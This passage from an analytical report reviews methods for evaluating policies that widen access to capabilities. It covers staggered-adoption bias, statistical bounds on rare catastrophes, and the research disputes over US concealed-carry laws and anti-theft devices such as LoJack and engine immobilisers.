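Adding a fourth state that never adopts and stays at 100 throughout moves the old regression's estimate to +9, which has the right sign but is still too small. The corrected methods that follow adopters over time then recover the full +25. When there is no such state, it helps to drop the last years of the data and see whether the result holds. Dropping year 4 from the three-state table changes the estimate from −3 to +10. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) recommended this check when it re-examined the effect of abolishing primary school fees in different countries, where about 26% of the country-years with the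 policy had negative weights.

We now know fairly well how often this matters in practice, at least in economics. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-run 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers. The sign changed in 14.9% of comparisons with one corrected method and in 12.0% with another. Many of these changes were noise around small effects. Hull estimated that the old regression gives a statistically significant answer with the wrong sign only 0.7% to 2.4% of the time. Sign changes were more common where a larger share of places had the policy from the start.

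Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, repeated the exercise on business journals and found more disagreement, with sign changes in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons. Those figures come from only about 30 papers, a few of which account for much of the disagreement. Designs in which every place eventually adopts were among the worst affected.

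An older study that used the standard regression is therefore worth re-running before anyone rejects it. Hull found that the corrected methods' margins of error were on average 9% or 40% wider, depending on the method, so a result may stop being statistically significant after correction only because the estimate is less precise. The corrected methods also don't fix the problems described earlier in this section. Like the old regression, they assume parallel trends, so they will give misleading results when a state adopted a law because its robberies were already climbing.

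### Harms too rare to count

All of these methods work only if the harm happens often enough to measure. If no one has carried out an attack with an engineered virus in either the places that gained access or the places that did not, each method subtracts zero from zero. The result contains almost no information about the effect of access, though it can be mistaken for a finding of no effect.

How little can be worked out. If a catastrophe has a yearly chance $p$ and the years are independent, the chance of $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. The highest yearly chance that still leaves such a clean record a 5% probability solves

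$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no event in $n$ years, the data still allow a yearly rate of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. The shortcut runs a little high for short records. Ten clean years allow a yearly chance of up to 26%, where $3/n$ would give 30%.

In the previous section's invented case, wide access saved 500 lives a year but risked an attack that kills 100,000. The expected deaths equal the lives saved if the chance of that attack is 0.5% a year. A researcher relying only on the absence of past attacks would need about 600 years without one to rule out a chance that high.

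Adding more countries to the record helps only if the danger arises separately in each one. A hundred countries watched for ten years make 1,000 country-years, and $3/n$ then gives an upper limit of 0.3% per country per year. That limit fails for a virus that crosses borders or a file that anyone in the world can download, because one event would strike many countries together, and the record is then effectively only ten years long. The formula also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, so decades without an attack before a capability spread are weak evidence about the years after. The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear attack, which on its own is compatible with a yearly chance of up to 3.7%, or about 31% over a decade, so studies of nuclear weapons have to use other evidence as well.

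A clean record is also compatible with a yearly chance of zero, so $3/n$ is not an estimate of the danger.

Frequent harms are a poor substitute for missing data on catastrophes, because different people commit them for different reasons. Most robbers want money and will give up if the risk gets too high. Someone who wants to kill thousands of strangers may not care about being caught, so a fall in robbery after people gain protection is very weak evidence about how that person would respond. Researchers can instead study the steps that come before a catastrophe, such as how many people have tried, where they got stuck, and whether the new capability would have got them past that point. OpenAI's biology tests on gpt-oss provided evidence of this kind. Such tests can show that a step has become easier, but someone still has to judge how many attackers were stuck there.

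### A checklist for any study

1. Find the stand-in for the world without wider access. Look for a graph showing that it moved in step with the adopting place for several years before the change, and be suspicious if there is no graph.
2. Look at the last years before the change. A spike or climb in harm there may be the reason for the change, and the study may be measuring that.
3. Ask how many people gained the capability who did not have it before, and whether the measure of access would move with crime even if access stayed the same.
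4. Check whether harm in the comparison places changed at the same moment. If it did, add the places together.
5. Ask who was counting the harm, and whether they began, stopped or improved their counting when access changed.
6. If places adopted at different times, check that the researchers kept earlier adopters out of the comparison group, or showed that leaving them out makes no difference.
7. Read the margin of error before accepting "no effect". If it includes a 20% fall and a 20% rise, the study has not settled anything.
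8. Ask whether the worst harm at stake ever occurred in the data. If it did not, divide 3 by the number of years, and compare the result with the risk you would be willing to accept.
9. Find out whether anyone else has re-run the analysis with the original data, and what happened to the result.

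## Reading a long dispute: laws on carrying guns

Researchers have argued since 1997 about whether letting more people carry hidden handguns makes everyone safer, and they have reanalyzed one another's data for almost as long. This makes the dispute a good case for trying the checklist.

In 1979 most US states either banned concealed handguns in public or gave permits at officials' discretion, usually to people who could show a particular need. Right-to-carry laws remove that discretion. The common form, a "shall-issue" law, requires officials to give a permit to almost any applicant who may legally own a gun. Permitless carry laws remove the permit requirement as well. Five states allowed concealed carrying in 1975, eight more passed shall-issue laws in the 1980s, and another 18 did so in the 1990s. By 2026, 29 states required no permit.

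### Lott and Mustard's result

The economists John Lott and David Mustard started the dispute in 1997 with a paper in the *Journal of Legal Studies*. They ran a two-way fixed effects regression on crime figures for US counties from 1977 to 1992, adjusting for other influences on crime. They found lower violent crime where states had right-to-carry laws, and estimated that there would have been about 1,570 fewer murders a year if the remaining states had adopted such laws in 1992.

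They attributed the result to deterrence, since a mugger cannot see who is carrying a concealed gun. They also suggested some displacement, with criminals switching to property crime because they were less likely to meet an armed victim.

In *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (2017), Donohue, Aneja and Weber reject the finding. But they call the earlier paper arguably one of the most consequential in criminology in 25 years, because it may well have encouraged legislatures to pass these laws.

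Most of the states that adopted right-to-carry laws in the 1990s did so after 1992, so the study covered few adopters and few years under each law. Crack cocaine pushed up violent crime in the late 1980s and early 1990s. If it hit states without right-to-carry laws harder, the laws would look protective even if they did nothing.

Lott and Mustard's model also had a problem with trends. Researchers later ran it on data up to 2014 and plotted gun murders for each year before and after adoption. Relative to other states, gun murders in the adopting states had been falling before the laws, and the fall stopped abruptly when the laws came in. A regression that only compares averages can make this look like a benefit. Suppose a state's gun murders, measured against other states, run at 100, 95, 90 and 85 in the four years before a law and then stay at 85. The average is 92.5 before the law and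 85 after it, so the law appears to reduce murders by 7.5, although the only change at adoption was that murders stopped falling.

### The National Research Council's verdict

Early re-analyses gave conflicting results, and several from 1998 found no clear effect. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, set up a committee to settle the matter. Its report came out in December 2004 and used data up to 2000.

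Fifteen of the 16 members concluded that they could not tell what effect the laws had, because the estimates changed too much with the choice of control variables (the other influences on crime that a researcher adjusts for). The political scientist James Q. Wilson dissented on one point, because he thought the evidence did show that murders fell when states adopted the laws. The other 15 replied that "the scientific evidence does not support his position."

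Wilson had noticed that most of the murder estimates pointed the same way. But many regressions on the same states and years share the same flaws, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate bodies of data. The majority found that the data could not show an effect in either direction. That is a weaker claim than finding the laws harmless, and both sides of the gun debate have had reason to blur the difference.

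### More years and a second method

Donohue, Aneja and Weber set out to do what the committee had asked for, using better data and newer methods. They added 14 years of crime figures, up to 2014, which brought in 11 more states that had adopted such laws. Their paper first circulated in 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019.

Donohue, Aneja and Weber began with a raw comparison. From 1977 to 2014, violent crime fell by 42.3% in the states that had resisted right-to-carry laws and by only 4.3% in the states that had adopted them. A model that allowed only for fixed differences between states and for national changes from year to year reduced the gap to about 20%. Adding their preferred controls reduced it further. *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime* (2019) reports that last estimate as about 9% more violent crime. Because the estimate shrank this much as controls were added, it might shrink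 again if someone found another important one, which is a reason to use a second method.

Their second method was synthetic control, the weighted blend of untreated states. They compared each of 33 states that adopted the law between 1981 and 2007 with its own blend for ten years afterwards. After ten years, violent crime was 13% to 15% higher than in the blends, depending on the variables used for matching. The median state was 12.3% higher, or 11.1% among the 26 states that most closely matched their blends before the law. Murder and property crime were also higher, but not by a statistically significant amount.

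The 9% and 14% estimates are compatible. The 9% is the average effect over all the years after adoption, while the 14% is the effect in the tenth year. The effect grew over time, plausibly because more people took out permits.

Donohue and colleagues also checked whether violent crime had followed similar trends in adopting and other states before the laws. In their preferred panel model it had, and violent crime in the adopting states began to rise in the year of adoption. Lott and Mustard's model failed the same check. When Donohue and colleagues ran that model on the longer data, they found evidence that murder increased after the laws, the reverse of the original finding.

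To convey the size of the effect, they compared it with the effect of imprisonment. By the usual estimate, a 1% larger prison population reduces crime by 0.15%, so an average adopting state would have to roughly double its prison population to cancel the rise.

### Moody and Marvell's objections

Moody and Marvell (2019), in *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?*, called these results "fragile and most likely incorrect". They raised three main points.

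Moody and Marvell's first objection was that Donohue and colleagues weighted each state by its population, so Texas counted far more than Wyoming. When Moody and Marvell weighted every state equally, the panel model showed no significant effect. Another method, designed for data that are noisier in some states than others, gave the same result.

Donohue and colleagues replied in *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime* that the choice of weights determines which question a study answers. In Moody and Marvell's own synthetic control estimates, the law had after ten years raised violent crime by 19.5% in Texas and lowered it by 36% in Wyoming. The average effect is a fall of 8.25% if the two states count equally, but a rise of 18.3% if they are weighted by population, because Texas had 28 million residents and Wyoming 600,000. Donohue and colleagues wanted to know how the laws affected the average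 American. They added that nearly everyone in this field uses population weights, and that Moody and Marvell had used them in earlier papers.

The defence is sound but incomplete. If a law has much the same effect everywhere, the weighted and unweighted estimates should be close. Donohue and colleagues conceded that the gap between them probably meant the model was misspecified, so they relied more on synthetic controls. The gap could also mean that the effect differs between large and small states, a possibility that later work on cities supports.

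They also argued that the unweighted models broke the parallel-trends assumption, because those models showed violent crime in the adopting states already falling relative to other states before the laws. In the simpler of the two models, violent crime would have been 7.2% lower after ten years, relative to other states, if that trend had continued. Actual crime stayed above the projected trend, and the gap was statistically significant from the sixth year on. This argument is weaker than the one about weights, since nobody knows whether the trend would have continued for a decade.

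Moody and Marvell's second point was that synthetic controls leave out important influences. The method matches states on data from before the law, so it does not adjust if an adopting state later loses police officers or its economy slumps. Donohue and colleagues answered that the result held with four different sets of matching variables, one of them from an earlier paper by Moody and Marvell. It also held when they left out any single comparison state, or New York and California together. These checks do not fully meet the objection, because all four sets match states only on data from before the law. The panel model does adjust for later changes, and it also found a rise, though a smaller one.

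The third point was that the laws had no net effect. Moody and Marvell ran their own synthetic controls on the 33 states and reported that crime had fallen in more states than it had risen in, but that there was no significant overall effect on murder or violent crime.

The reply's most damaging criticism was that Moody and Marvell had misclassified states. In their panel data, they coded North Dakota and South Dakota as never adopting a right-to-carry law, although both did in 1985. In their synthetic controls, they treated Alabama as having no such law until 2014 and used it as a comparison for 26 states. Donohue and colleagues date Alabama's law to 1975, as do the National Rifle Association (NRA) and Lott himself. Donohue and colleagues counted 57 wrong decisions in all about which states could serve as comparisons.

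Idaho shows how a poor match can produce a false benefit. In 1991, the first full year of its law, Idaho had 290 violent crimes per 100,000 people, while Moody and Marvell's synthetic Idaho had about 500. They counted this gap as a drop of more than 40% caused by the law, even though it existed before the law could have had any effect. Over the following ten years, violent crime fell by 16% in the real Idaho and 35% in the synthetic one, so the real state improved less. Donohue and colleagues' synthetic Idaho was also an imperfect match, starting at 344, but they measured changes from the starting gap and so did not count the gap as an effect of the law.

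They then added up Moody and Marvell's state estimates, weighting by population, and found a rise in violent crime. The table compares that total with their own. The figures are the percentages by which violent crime exceeded the synthetic controls.

| Years after adoption | Donohue and colleagues | Moody and Marvell's estimates, added up by Donohue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 7.2 |
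| 3 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The right-hand column is weaker support than it looks, because its immediate rise of 7% probably reflects the same starting gaps that Donohue and colleagues criticised in Idaho. Their defence would be that the large states, which dominate the weighted total, had much better matches, with an average error of 8.5% in the nine largest states and 48.3% in the nine smallest. The left-hand column is more believable because it starts at zero.

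Donohue and colleagues also disagreed with Moody and Marvell's count of states. For violent crime, Moody and Marvell's preferred method gave 14 states with significant rises and 12 with significant falls, while Donohue and colleagues got 15 and 8. So even the study that found the laws harmful on average found some states where violent crime fell.

### A new claim of fewer murders

In 2022 Moody and Lott studied murder again, using data from 1970 to 2014. They concluded that shall-issue laws reduce murder, that permitless carry reduces it more, and that the states that adopted early gained most because they made permits easier to get. Lott used the permitless result in newspaper articles urging states to drop their permit requirements.

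Bondy, Cai and Donohue (2023), in *Estimating the effect of U.S. concealed carry laws on homicide*, re-ran Moody and Lott's analysis using their public data and code. They first found an error in Moody and Lott's published paper. It reported a coefficient for permitless carry that implied 14.7% fewer murders, but the coefficient in Moody and Lott's own computer log implied 10% fewer.

The result for permitless carry depended on very little data. Only 18 of the 2,249 yearly state observations came from states with permitless carry, and 11 of those were from Alaska. Alaska had 39 murders in the year before its law, 43 in the third year after it and 27 in the fourth. One such drop in a small state becomes a fall of more than 40% in the estimate. Alaska had 59 murders in 2015, after the data ended.

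Bondy and colleagues tested how often chance could produce the result. They picked three shall-issue states at random and pretended that those states had adopted permitless carry in the years when the real three did. They repeated this 1,000 times, and 365 of the runs produced a larger coefficient than the real laws did. Moody and Lott had reported odds of less than 1 in 100 of that happening by chance.

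The model also estimated that permitless carry cut murders by about 20% in the years before it took effect, which is a clear failure of the trends check.

The estimated effect of shall-issue laws, a fall in murder of about 5.5%, was just as fragile. Removing two of the 2,249 observations made it statistically insignificant. These were North Dakota in 1994, where murders fell from 11 the year before to one, and South Dakota in 1992, where they fell from 12 to four. Moody and Lott had not weighted by population, so each of these counted as much as a year in California. With weights, the fall in murder was no longer statistically significant.

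Bondy and colleagues also blamed staggered-adoption bias, the distortion that comes from using earlier adopters as a comparison group for later ones. With de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's corrected method, the estimated effect of shall-issue laws on murder changed from a fall of 5.5% to a rise of about 2%. Bondy and colleagues wrote that this showed the bias to be significant, which is too strong, because the margin of error on the new estimate runs from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 20% and easily includes the original figure. With the correction, the data cannot settle the effect on murder. The failed trends check and the two tiny observations from the Dakotas weaken the original claim more.

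Their last test compared each of 30 adopting states only with states that never adopted. Murder rose by about 11% in the average state, and by more in states that did not require safety training or a permit fee. If easy permits deterred murderers, as Moody and Lott argued, that difference should have gone the other way. Bondy and colleagues did not endorse these estimates either, because they kept Moody and Lott's model. A model whose estimate is −5.5%, +2% or +11% depending on the comparison group cannot support a law.

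### How lawful carrying could raise crime

Donohue, Aneja and Weber list several ways crime could rise even though people who take out permits are mostly law-abiding. Some permit holders shoot people in quarrels they would otherwise have lost or walked away from. Criminals who expect armed victims may carry guns more often and use them sooner. Police have more complaints to handle and more armed people to worry about. People who take guns out of the house also lose them or have them stolen from their cars.

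Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?*, tested the last two routes on 217 American cities from 1979 to 2019. In the revised version of June 2023, violent crime rose by about 20% after the laws in cities with more than 250,000 people. In the smallest cities in the study, with 100,000 to 126,000 people, the estimated rise was 2% and not significant. This may be why the weights matter so much in the state studies.

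In the large cities, the value of stolen guns rose by about 50%, and the share of violent crimes that police solved fell by about 9%. The June 2022 version put these figures at 35% and 13%, and people still quote them. Because the laws took effect in different cities at different times, the researchers also ran the corrected method. The results for violent crime and gun theft were much the same, but the estimated fall in the share of crimes solved doubled to 18%, with a wider margin of error that just includes zero.

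The raw figures show the same pattern. Violent crimes per 1,000 residents fell from 15.4 in 1979 to 6.0 in 2019 in large cities that never came under such a law, and from 9.7 to 8.1 in those that did. The first group started much higher and so had further to fall, which is why the researchers used the regressions and the trends check instead.

To estimate how much of the rise in violent crime came from stolen guns and unsolved crimes, the researchers checked whether violence rose most in the cities with the biggest rises in gun theft and the biggest falls in crimes solved. On average it did, and the two factors together accounted for 26% to 31% of the rise. With only 39 cities to compare, neither link was statistically significant. More violence could also be causing the fall in crimes solved, since it leaves police with less time for each case. Even if both links are causal, roughly 70%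 of the rise has no tested explanation.

The paper also describes separate, more direct evidence on theft. A 2023 study by Stephen Billings matched permit holders in a North Carolina county with similar people who had no permit, and found that the permit holders were 268% more likely to have a gun stolen. People who choose to carry may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. When honest people have more guns, thieves have more to steal, so some of the guns meant for defense end up with attackers.

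Stolen guns also cross state lines. Studies of guns recovered by police in Chicago and Boston found that 60% to 70% came from other states. If a right-to-carry law in one state leads to more guns reaching criminals in a neighbouring state, studies that use the neighbour as a comparison will understate the law's harm.

Critics dispute these routes too. A May 2024 paper by Moody and Lott concludes that carry laws neither increase gun theft nor make police less effective, according to the NRA's article *Crime Prevention Research Center* (2024). Lott founded the Crime Prevention Research Center, and Moody is its chief economist. Donohue has served as an expert witness in lawsuits over gun laws. These facts don't show that anyone's numbers are wrong, but they make the public data and code more valuable.

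### The move to permitless carry

Half of US states have stopped requiring a permit to carry a gun since 2010, most of them after 2015. The first solid studies of that change have only just appeared. Bondy and colleagues warned in 2023 that it was too early to judge its effects.

*Jumping the Gun* (*Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, 2026), by Susan Parker of Northwestern University, studies 11 states that adopted permitless carry from 2015 to 2019. It uses monthly crime figures from thousands of police agencies and a method that keeps earlier adopters out of the comparison group. In the year after adoption, violent crime rose by about 7% and assaults with guns by about 12%. Assaults with other weapons and property crime did not change significantly. If something else, such as a worsening economy, had been making these states more violent, it would probably have raised other assaults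 too.

In *Guns in Public*, her summary of the study, Parker says gun assaults began to rise after legislatures passed the laws but before the laws took effect. She thinks gun owners started carrying early, and surveys show that the number of people who carry concealed guns rose from about 9 million in 2015 to 16 million in 2019. A rise before a law takes effect can also be a sign of some other cause, but her explanation is more likely here because the rise followed the passage of the laws and appeared only in gun assaults.

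Parker lists other limits. The states she studied, which include Kansas, Maine and West Virginia, are less urban than the country as a whole and have less gun violence, and she followed them for only one year. Texas, Florida and Ohio have since stopped requiring permits.

Li and DeSimone also found more violence in *Effect of Permitless Carry on Deaths & Crime*, a set of conference slides from 2025. Handgun murders rose by about 10% of their average level, while murders with other weapons barely changed. Robbery did not change, although it should fall first if carrying guns deters crime, since robbers choose their victims and often work in the street. Donohue and colleagues found that robbery in large cities rose sharply after right-to-carry laws.

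These laws could still deter some crime while causing more than they prevent. Every study here measures a law's net effect, which combines the crimes it prevents and the crimes it adds. Counting how often victims defend themselves with a gun can't isolate deterrence, because the count misses robbers who stayed at home for fear of an armed victim. In one five-year study, victims of violent crime in the United States did not defend themselves with a gun 99.2% of the time, which suggests that armed victims rarely stop crimes in progress. Deterred crimes would show up only as a lower total, and the totals have not gone down.

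### Studies of gun supply

Carrying laws change where people may take their guns. Other researchers have studied the separate question of what happens when there are more guns, or more dangerous ones. A law could increase carrying without increasing ownership.

Nobody counts the guns in American homes each year, so Mark Duggan's "More Guns, More Crime" (2001) used sales of a large gun magazine to estimate gun ownership by state and county. Where sales rose, murders rose afterwards, and almost all of the increase was in murders with guns. That specificity is the same kind of evidence as Parker's. Duggan also checked the carrying laws directly and found no sign that they had increased gun ownership or reduced crime.

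Magazine sales are a rough measure of gun ownership, but the bigger worry is reverse causation, since rising murders may lead people to buy guns. Duggan found that ownership rose before murders did, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Arindrajit Dube, Oeindrila Dube and Omar García-Ponce found a cleaner comparison in "Cross-Border Spillover" (2013). In 2004 the US Congress let a federal ban on certain semi-automatic rifles expire. California kept its own ban, while Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none, so the rifles became easier to buy along the Mexican border in those three states but not in California. After 2004, murders rose more in Mexican towns near the three states than in towns near California. Police also seized more guns near the three states. Violence in small Mexican towns did not lead Congress to let the ban expire, which rules out the usual form of reverse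 causation.

The rise was largest in areas with heavy drug trafficking where local elections had recently become competitive. The researchers think this competition had broken up informal deals between cartels and local officials. The effect of the guns therefore depended on who was ready to use them. Fighting between cartels is also the main rival explanation for the rise, since it did not spread evenly along the border.

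Neither study tests whether arming defenders protects them. Ordinary Mexicans could hardly buy guns legally, so the extra rifles went mostly to criminals. Dube and colleagues measured the spread of guns to attackers, with little matching spread to defenders.

Both studies are also about murder, but more than half of gun deaths in the United States are suicides, which fall outside this report's definition of misuse. According to RAND (2026), a research organisation that spent ten years reviewing the evidence on American gun laws, 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states is associated with household gun ownership.

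### How firm the evidence is now

RAND grades the evidence on each gun law, and its grade for carrying laws has risen. In its earlier reviews, RAND found "limited" evidence, the third of its five levels, that these laws increase violent crime. In *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), it rated the evidence that shall-issue laws increase gun violence "supportive", the highest level. The fifth and last edition, published in January 2026, covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports that this edition again gives the top grade to the finding that shall-issue laws increase murder and violent crime overall. Rosanna Smart, who helped lead the reviews, told The Trace (2024), a news site that covers guns, that the research was "pretty robust and consistent".

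The grade is also based on research by people other than Donohue. RAND's own researchers, using a different statistical method, estimated a 99% probability that the laws raised gun murders one year later, although the effect seemed to weaken over time. Several teams that share no authors with Donohue's have also found more violence.

Some critics remain unconvinced. Robert VerBruggen of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reviewed the research in 2022 and thought it had not settled the issue. *State Level Firearm Concealed Carry Legislation and Rates of Homicide* (2019), written by a group of surgeons, used data from 1986 to 2015 and found no link between carry laws and murder or other violent crime. Lott recently pointed out in California Insider that more Americans are carrying guns while murder was heading for a record low in 2025. This is a before-and-after comparison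 for a whole country, which is the weakest kind, and murder had jumped in 2020, so it was likely to fall back whatever the law.

The claim that right-to-carry laws reduce violent crime has held up poorly. The studies behind it failed checks on trends, depended on a handful of murders in small states, or contained coding errors, and correcting these faults tends to make the result disappear or reverse. The laws are very unlikely to bring the large benefits Lott and Mustard reported.

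The evidence that right-to-carry laws increase violent crime is good but not conclusive. Most of the state studies fit a rise of around 10% after a decade, with a larger rise in big cities and little in small ones. I would treat that figure as rough, because it depends on weighting states by population and because no study has fully explained where the extra crime comes from. The effect on murder is less certain than RAND's grade suggests. Donohue and colleagues found no significant rise in murder using synthetic controls, and Bondy and colleagues' corrected estimate could not rule out a fall.

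Better estimates may be hard to get. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down New York's rule that applicants must show "proper cause" for a permit, and other states with similar laws had to loosen them too. Researchers had been using those states as the comparison group. Studies of the years since can still compare permitless states with shall-issue ones, but they can measure only the effect of dropping the permit requirement.

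## Checking for displacement: devices against car theft

Anti-theft devices are the most favourable case for wide access because, unlike handguns, they are of no use to criminals. Researchers have measured how thieves adapt to two of these devices, and the response depends largely on what a thief can tell about a car before stealing it.

### A tracker that thieves cannot see

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 95% of stolen cars with LoJack were recovered, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it.

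The company allows no sticker or other outward sign, as Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, explain. Buying LoJack therefore does not make a thief less likely to pick that particular car. It makes every car a little riskier to steal. If a share $s$ of cars has the tracker and a thief takes $n$ cars at random, the chance of taking at least one with a tracker is

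$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

If 3% of cars have trackers, a joyrider who steals one car has a 3% chance of taking one with a tracker. A professional who steals 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of taking at least one, and a professional who steals 100 has a 95% chance. Trackers can also lead police to chop shops, which are garages that strip stolen cars for parts. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack trackers helped police break up 53 chop shops.

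Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, tested whether this protected people who had not bought the device. LoJack works only with police cooperation, so the company needed approval market by market. It began in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988 and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. The staggered dates allow a comparison because the time officials take to approve a radio system has little to do with future car theft. According to *Lojack*, a set of university teaching slides about the study, the data covered 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and included information on their economies, police and age structure.

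After LoJack arrived, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state. Other crimes did not change appreciably. Thieves apparently did not move to the suburbs or switch to burglary. In central cities, every three trackers prevented about one theft a year.

The effect per percentage point of cars fitted is harder to estimate. The slides give 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 residents in the cities with LoJack. If those residents own 500 cars, fitting 1% of them means 5 trackers, which would prevent about 1.7 of the 18 thefts, or 9%. But *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) cites Ayres and Levitt for a 60% fall when 2% of cars have the device, which is 30% per point. Some of the gap may be because the first few trackers reduce theft the most, as Gonzalez-Navarro says both studies suggest. On either estimate the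 effect was large for the small share of cars fitted, which was only about 2% after LoJack had been in a market for five years.

Most of the benefit went to other people. In the same imagined city, thieves steal 3.6% of cars a year, so a tracker that cuts the loss by $3,000 saves its owner about $108 a year. The tracker also prevents a third of a $4,000 theft, which saves everyone else about $1,300. The owner's share is about 8% of the total, in line with Ayres and Levitt's finding that owners get less than 10%. They estimate that in high-crime areas, one more tracker benefits society by up to 15 times its cost. Owners who compare only their own gain with a one-time price of $695 will buy too few trackers.

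The choice of cities is the most likely source of error in this result. LoJack went to cities with more car theft, 18 per 1,000 residents against an average of 12 across all the cities studied. If theft had just jumped there, it might have fallen back without LoJack. Boston's 50% fall after LoJack arrived is only a before-and-after comparison. Better evidence is that other crimes stayed steady, since they would probably have fallen too if the cities were simply becoming safer.

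The estimate could also be too high if LoJack shifted thefts to distant cities, as in the earlier example of the two towns. Cook and MacDonald, writing 13 years later, still relied on the original estimates and knew of no other anti-theft device with a thorough cost-benefit analysis. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the estimate of its size depends heavily on one paper.

### When thieves know which cars have it

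Ford began paying in 2001 to put LoJack in certain new models sold in four Mexican states, which include Mexico City and Guadalajara. The first was the Windstar minivan. The device was as well hidden as in Boston, but dealers advertised the programme heavily, and anyone who saw the advertisements knew which new Fords carried LoJack.

Gonzalez-Navarro obtained records of thefts reported to Mexican insurers from 1999 to 2004, with the model and state of each car. He compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state. He avoided difference-in-differences because displaced thefts could distort the comparison states. Theft rates for the future LoJack models had been flat before the programme. Ford also wanted to sell more cars, so it had little reason to pick models according to theft trends.

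| Cars | Thefts a year before the programme | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in the four states | 247 | 119 fewer (−48%) |
| The same models in other states | 42 | 22 more (+52%) |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | 298 fewer (−8%), not significant |
| Other models in other states | 824 | 42 more (+5%), not significant |

The insurers' records include stolen cars that police later recovered, so the fall of 119 means that thieves took fewer cars, not that police recovered more. Additional thefts of the same models elsewhere offset about 18% of that fall. The theft risk for those models rose by 156% in the nearest states, while the rise in more distant states was not significant. Gonzalez-Navarro's explanation is that thieves steal for parts, and a buyer who needs a Windstar door cannot use one from another model.

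The 18% figure excludes thefts of other models, for which the evidence is weak. The best estimate is that these thefts fell by 298 in the four states, which suggests a slight gain for owners of those models. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 760 fewer thefts to about 165 more. Since the programme prevented 119 thefts, the data cannot rule out that all of them moved to other models.

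The estimate of displacement also changed between versions of the study. In an early draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) reported that protected cars had 55% fewer thefts but that "most of the averted thefts" had moved to neighbouring states. The draft covered a slightly longer period than the later version, grouped the cars differently and used another statistical model. The estimated fall in thefts of protected cars was nearly the same in the later version, but estimated displacement dropped from most of the prevented thefts to less than a fifth.

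One check in the published paper treats the most distant states as an unaffected comparison group. It gives a fall of about 43% for protected cars and the same rise for those models elsewhere. Gonzalez-Navarro has made the replication files public, so anyone can test other choices.

Thieves might also have turned to other crimes. Convictions for theft rose by about 10% in the LoJack states, a change that just missed statistical significance in a sample of 28 yearly figures. This could mean that police caught more car thieves or that car thieves started stealing other things.

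After the first year, Ford owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the LoJack service, and only 60% did. Thieves could not see who had paid. The theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and still 44% lower in the second, so owners who let the service lapse seem to have kept most of the protection. Among those cars, LoJack was working as it had in the United States, where thieves also could not tell which cars were protected.

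### A device in every new car

An engine immobiliser is an electronic lock that stops a car from starting without the right key. The European Union made it compulsory in all new cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. Whether a car had the device depended on when it was built, not on how much its owner feared theft, which largely removes the problem of reverse causation.

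van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimate that it reduced car theft by 40% after accounting for displacement. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700. Most estimates of what a car theft costs society are several times higher.

The working paper *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) gives more detail on displacement. Van Ours and Vollaard compared 24 car models from 1995 to 2008, allowing for each car's age, model and year of manufacture. They reported that immobilizers cut the theft risk by 72% but that the risk for older cars without them rose by 26%, for a net fall of 46%.

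Those percentages need correcting. The regression predicts the logarithm of the theft rate, and van Ours and Vollaard read its coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A coefficient of −0.72 multiplies the theft rate by $e^{-0.72}$, or about 0.49, so the fall is 51%. After correction, the rise for older cars is 30% and the net fall is 37%, close to the published 40%.

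The word "net" can mislead too, because the 37% covers only cars that had the device and leaves out the thefts that moved to older cars. Those thefts still have to be added back. The 37% corrects a different error. The 51% overstates the protection because it compares protected cars with older cars to which thefts had already shifted, while the 37% compares them with older cars before that shift began.

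Suppose half of all cars have the device, and each half would otherwise suffer 100 thefts. Thefts from protected cars fall to 63 and thefts from the others rise to 130, for a total of 193 instead of 200. If 90% of cars have it, the total falls to about 139. This calculation is crude, because displacement should grow as more cars become protected, and the margin of error for the estimated rise in thefts of older cars runs from roughly zero to two-thirds. But it suggests that the early benefit to society was much smaller than the headline figure. A fall of around 40% is more realistic once nearly every car has the device.

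Thieves could partly tell which cars were protected, because Dutch number plates show roughly when a car was first registered and some older designs never had the device as standard. But the last cars built without it were stolen less often than slightly older ones. They looked almost the same as protected cars, so the device may have deterred thieves from stealing them too, although van Ours and Vollaard lacked the data to confirm this.

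If some other security feature had spread just as suddenly, it could account for part of the fall. Van Ours and Vollaard found that central locking and car alarms had spread much more slowly. The models also became protected in different years, between 1995 and 1998, which makes a single outside cause less likely.

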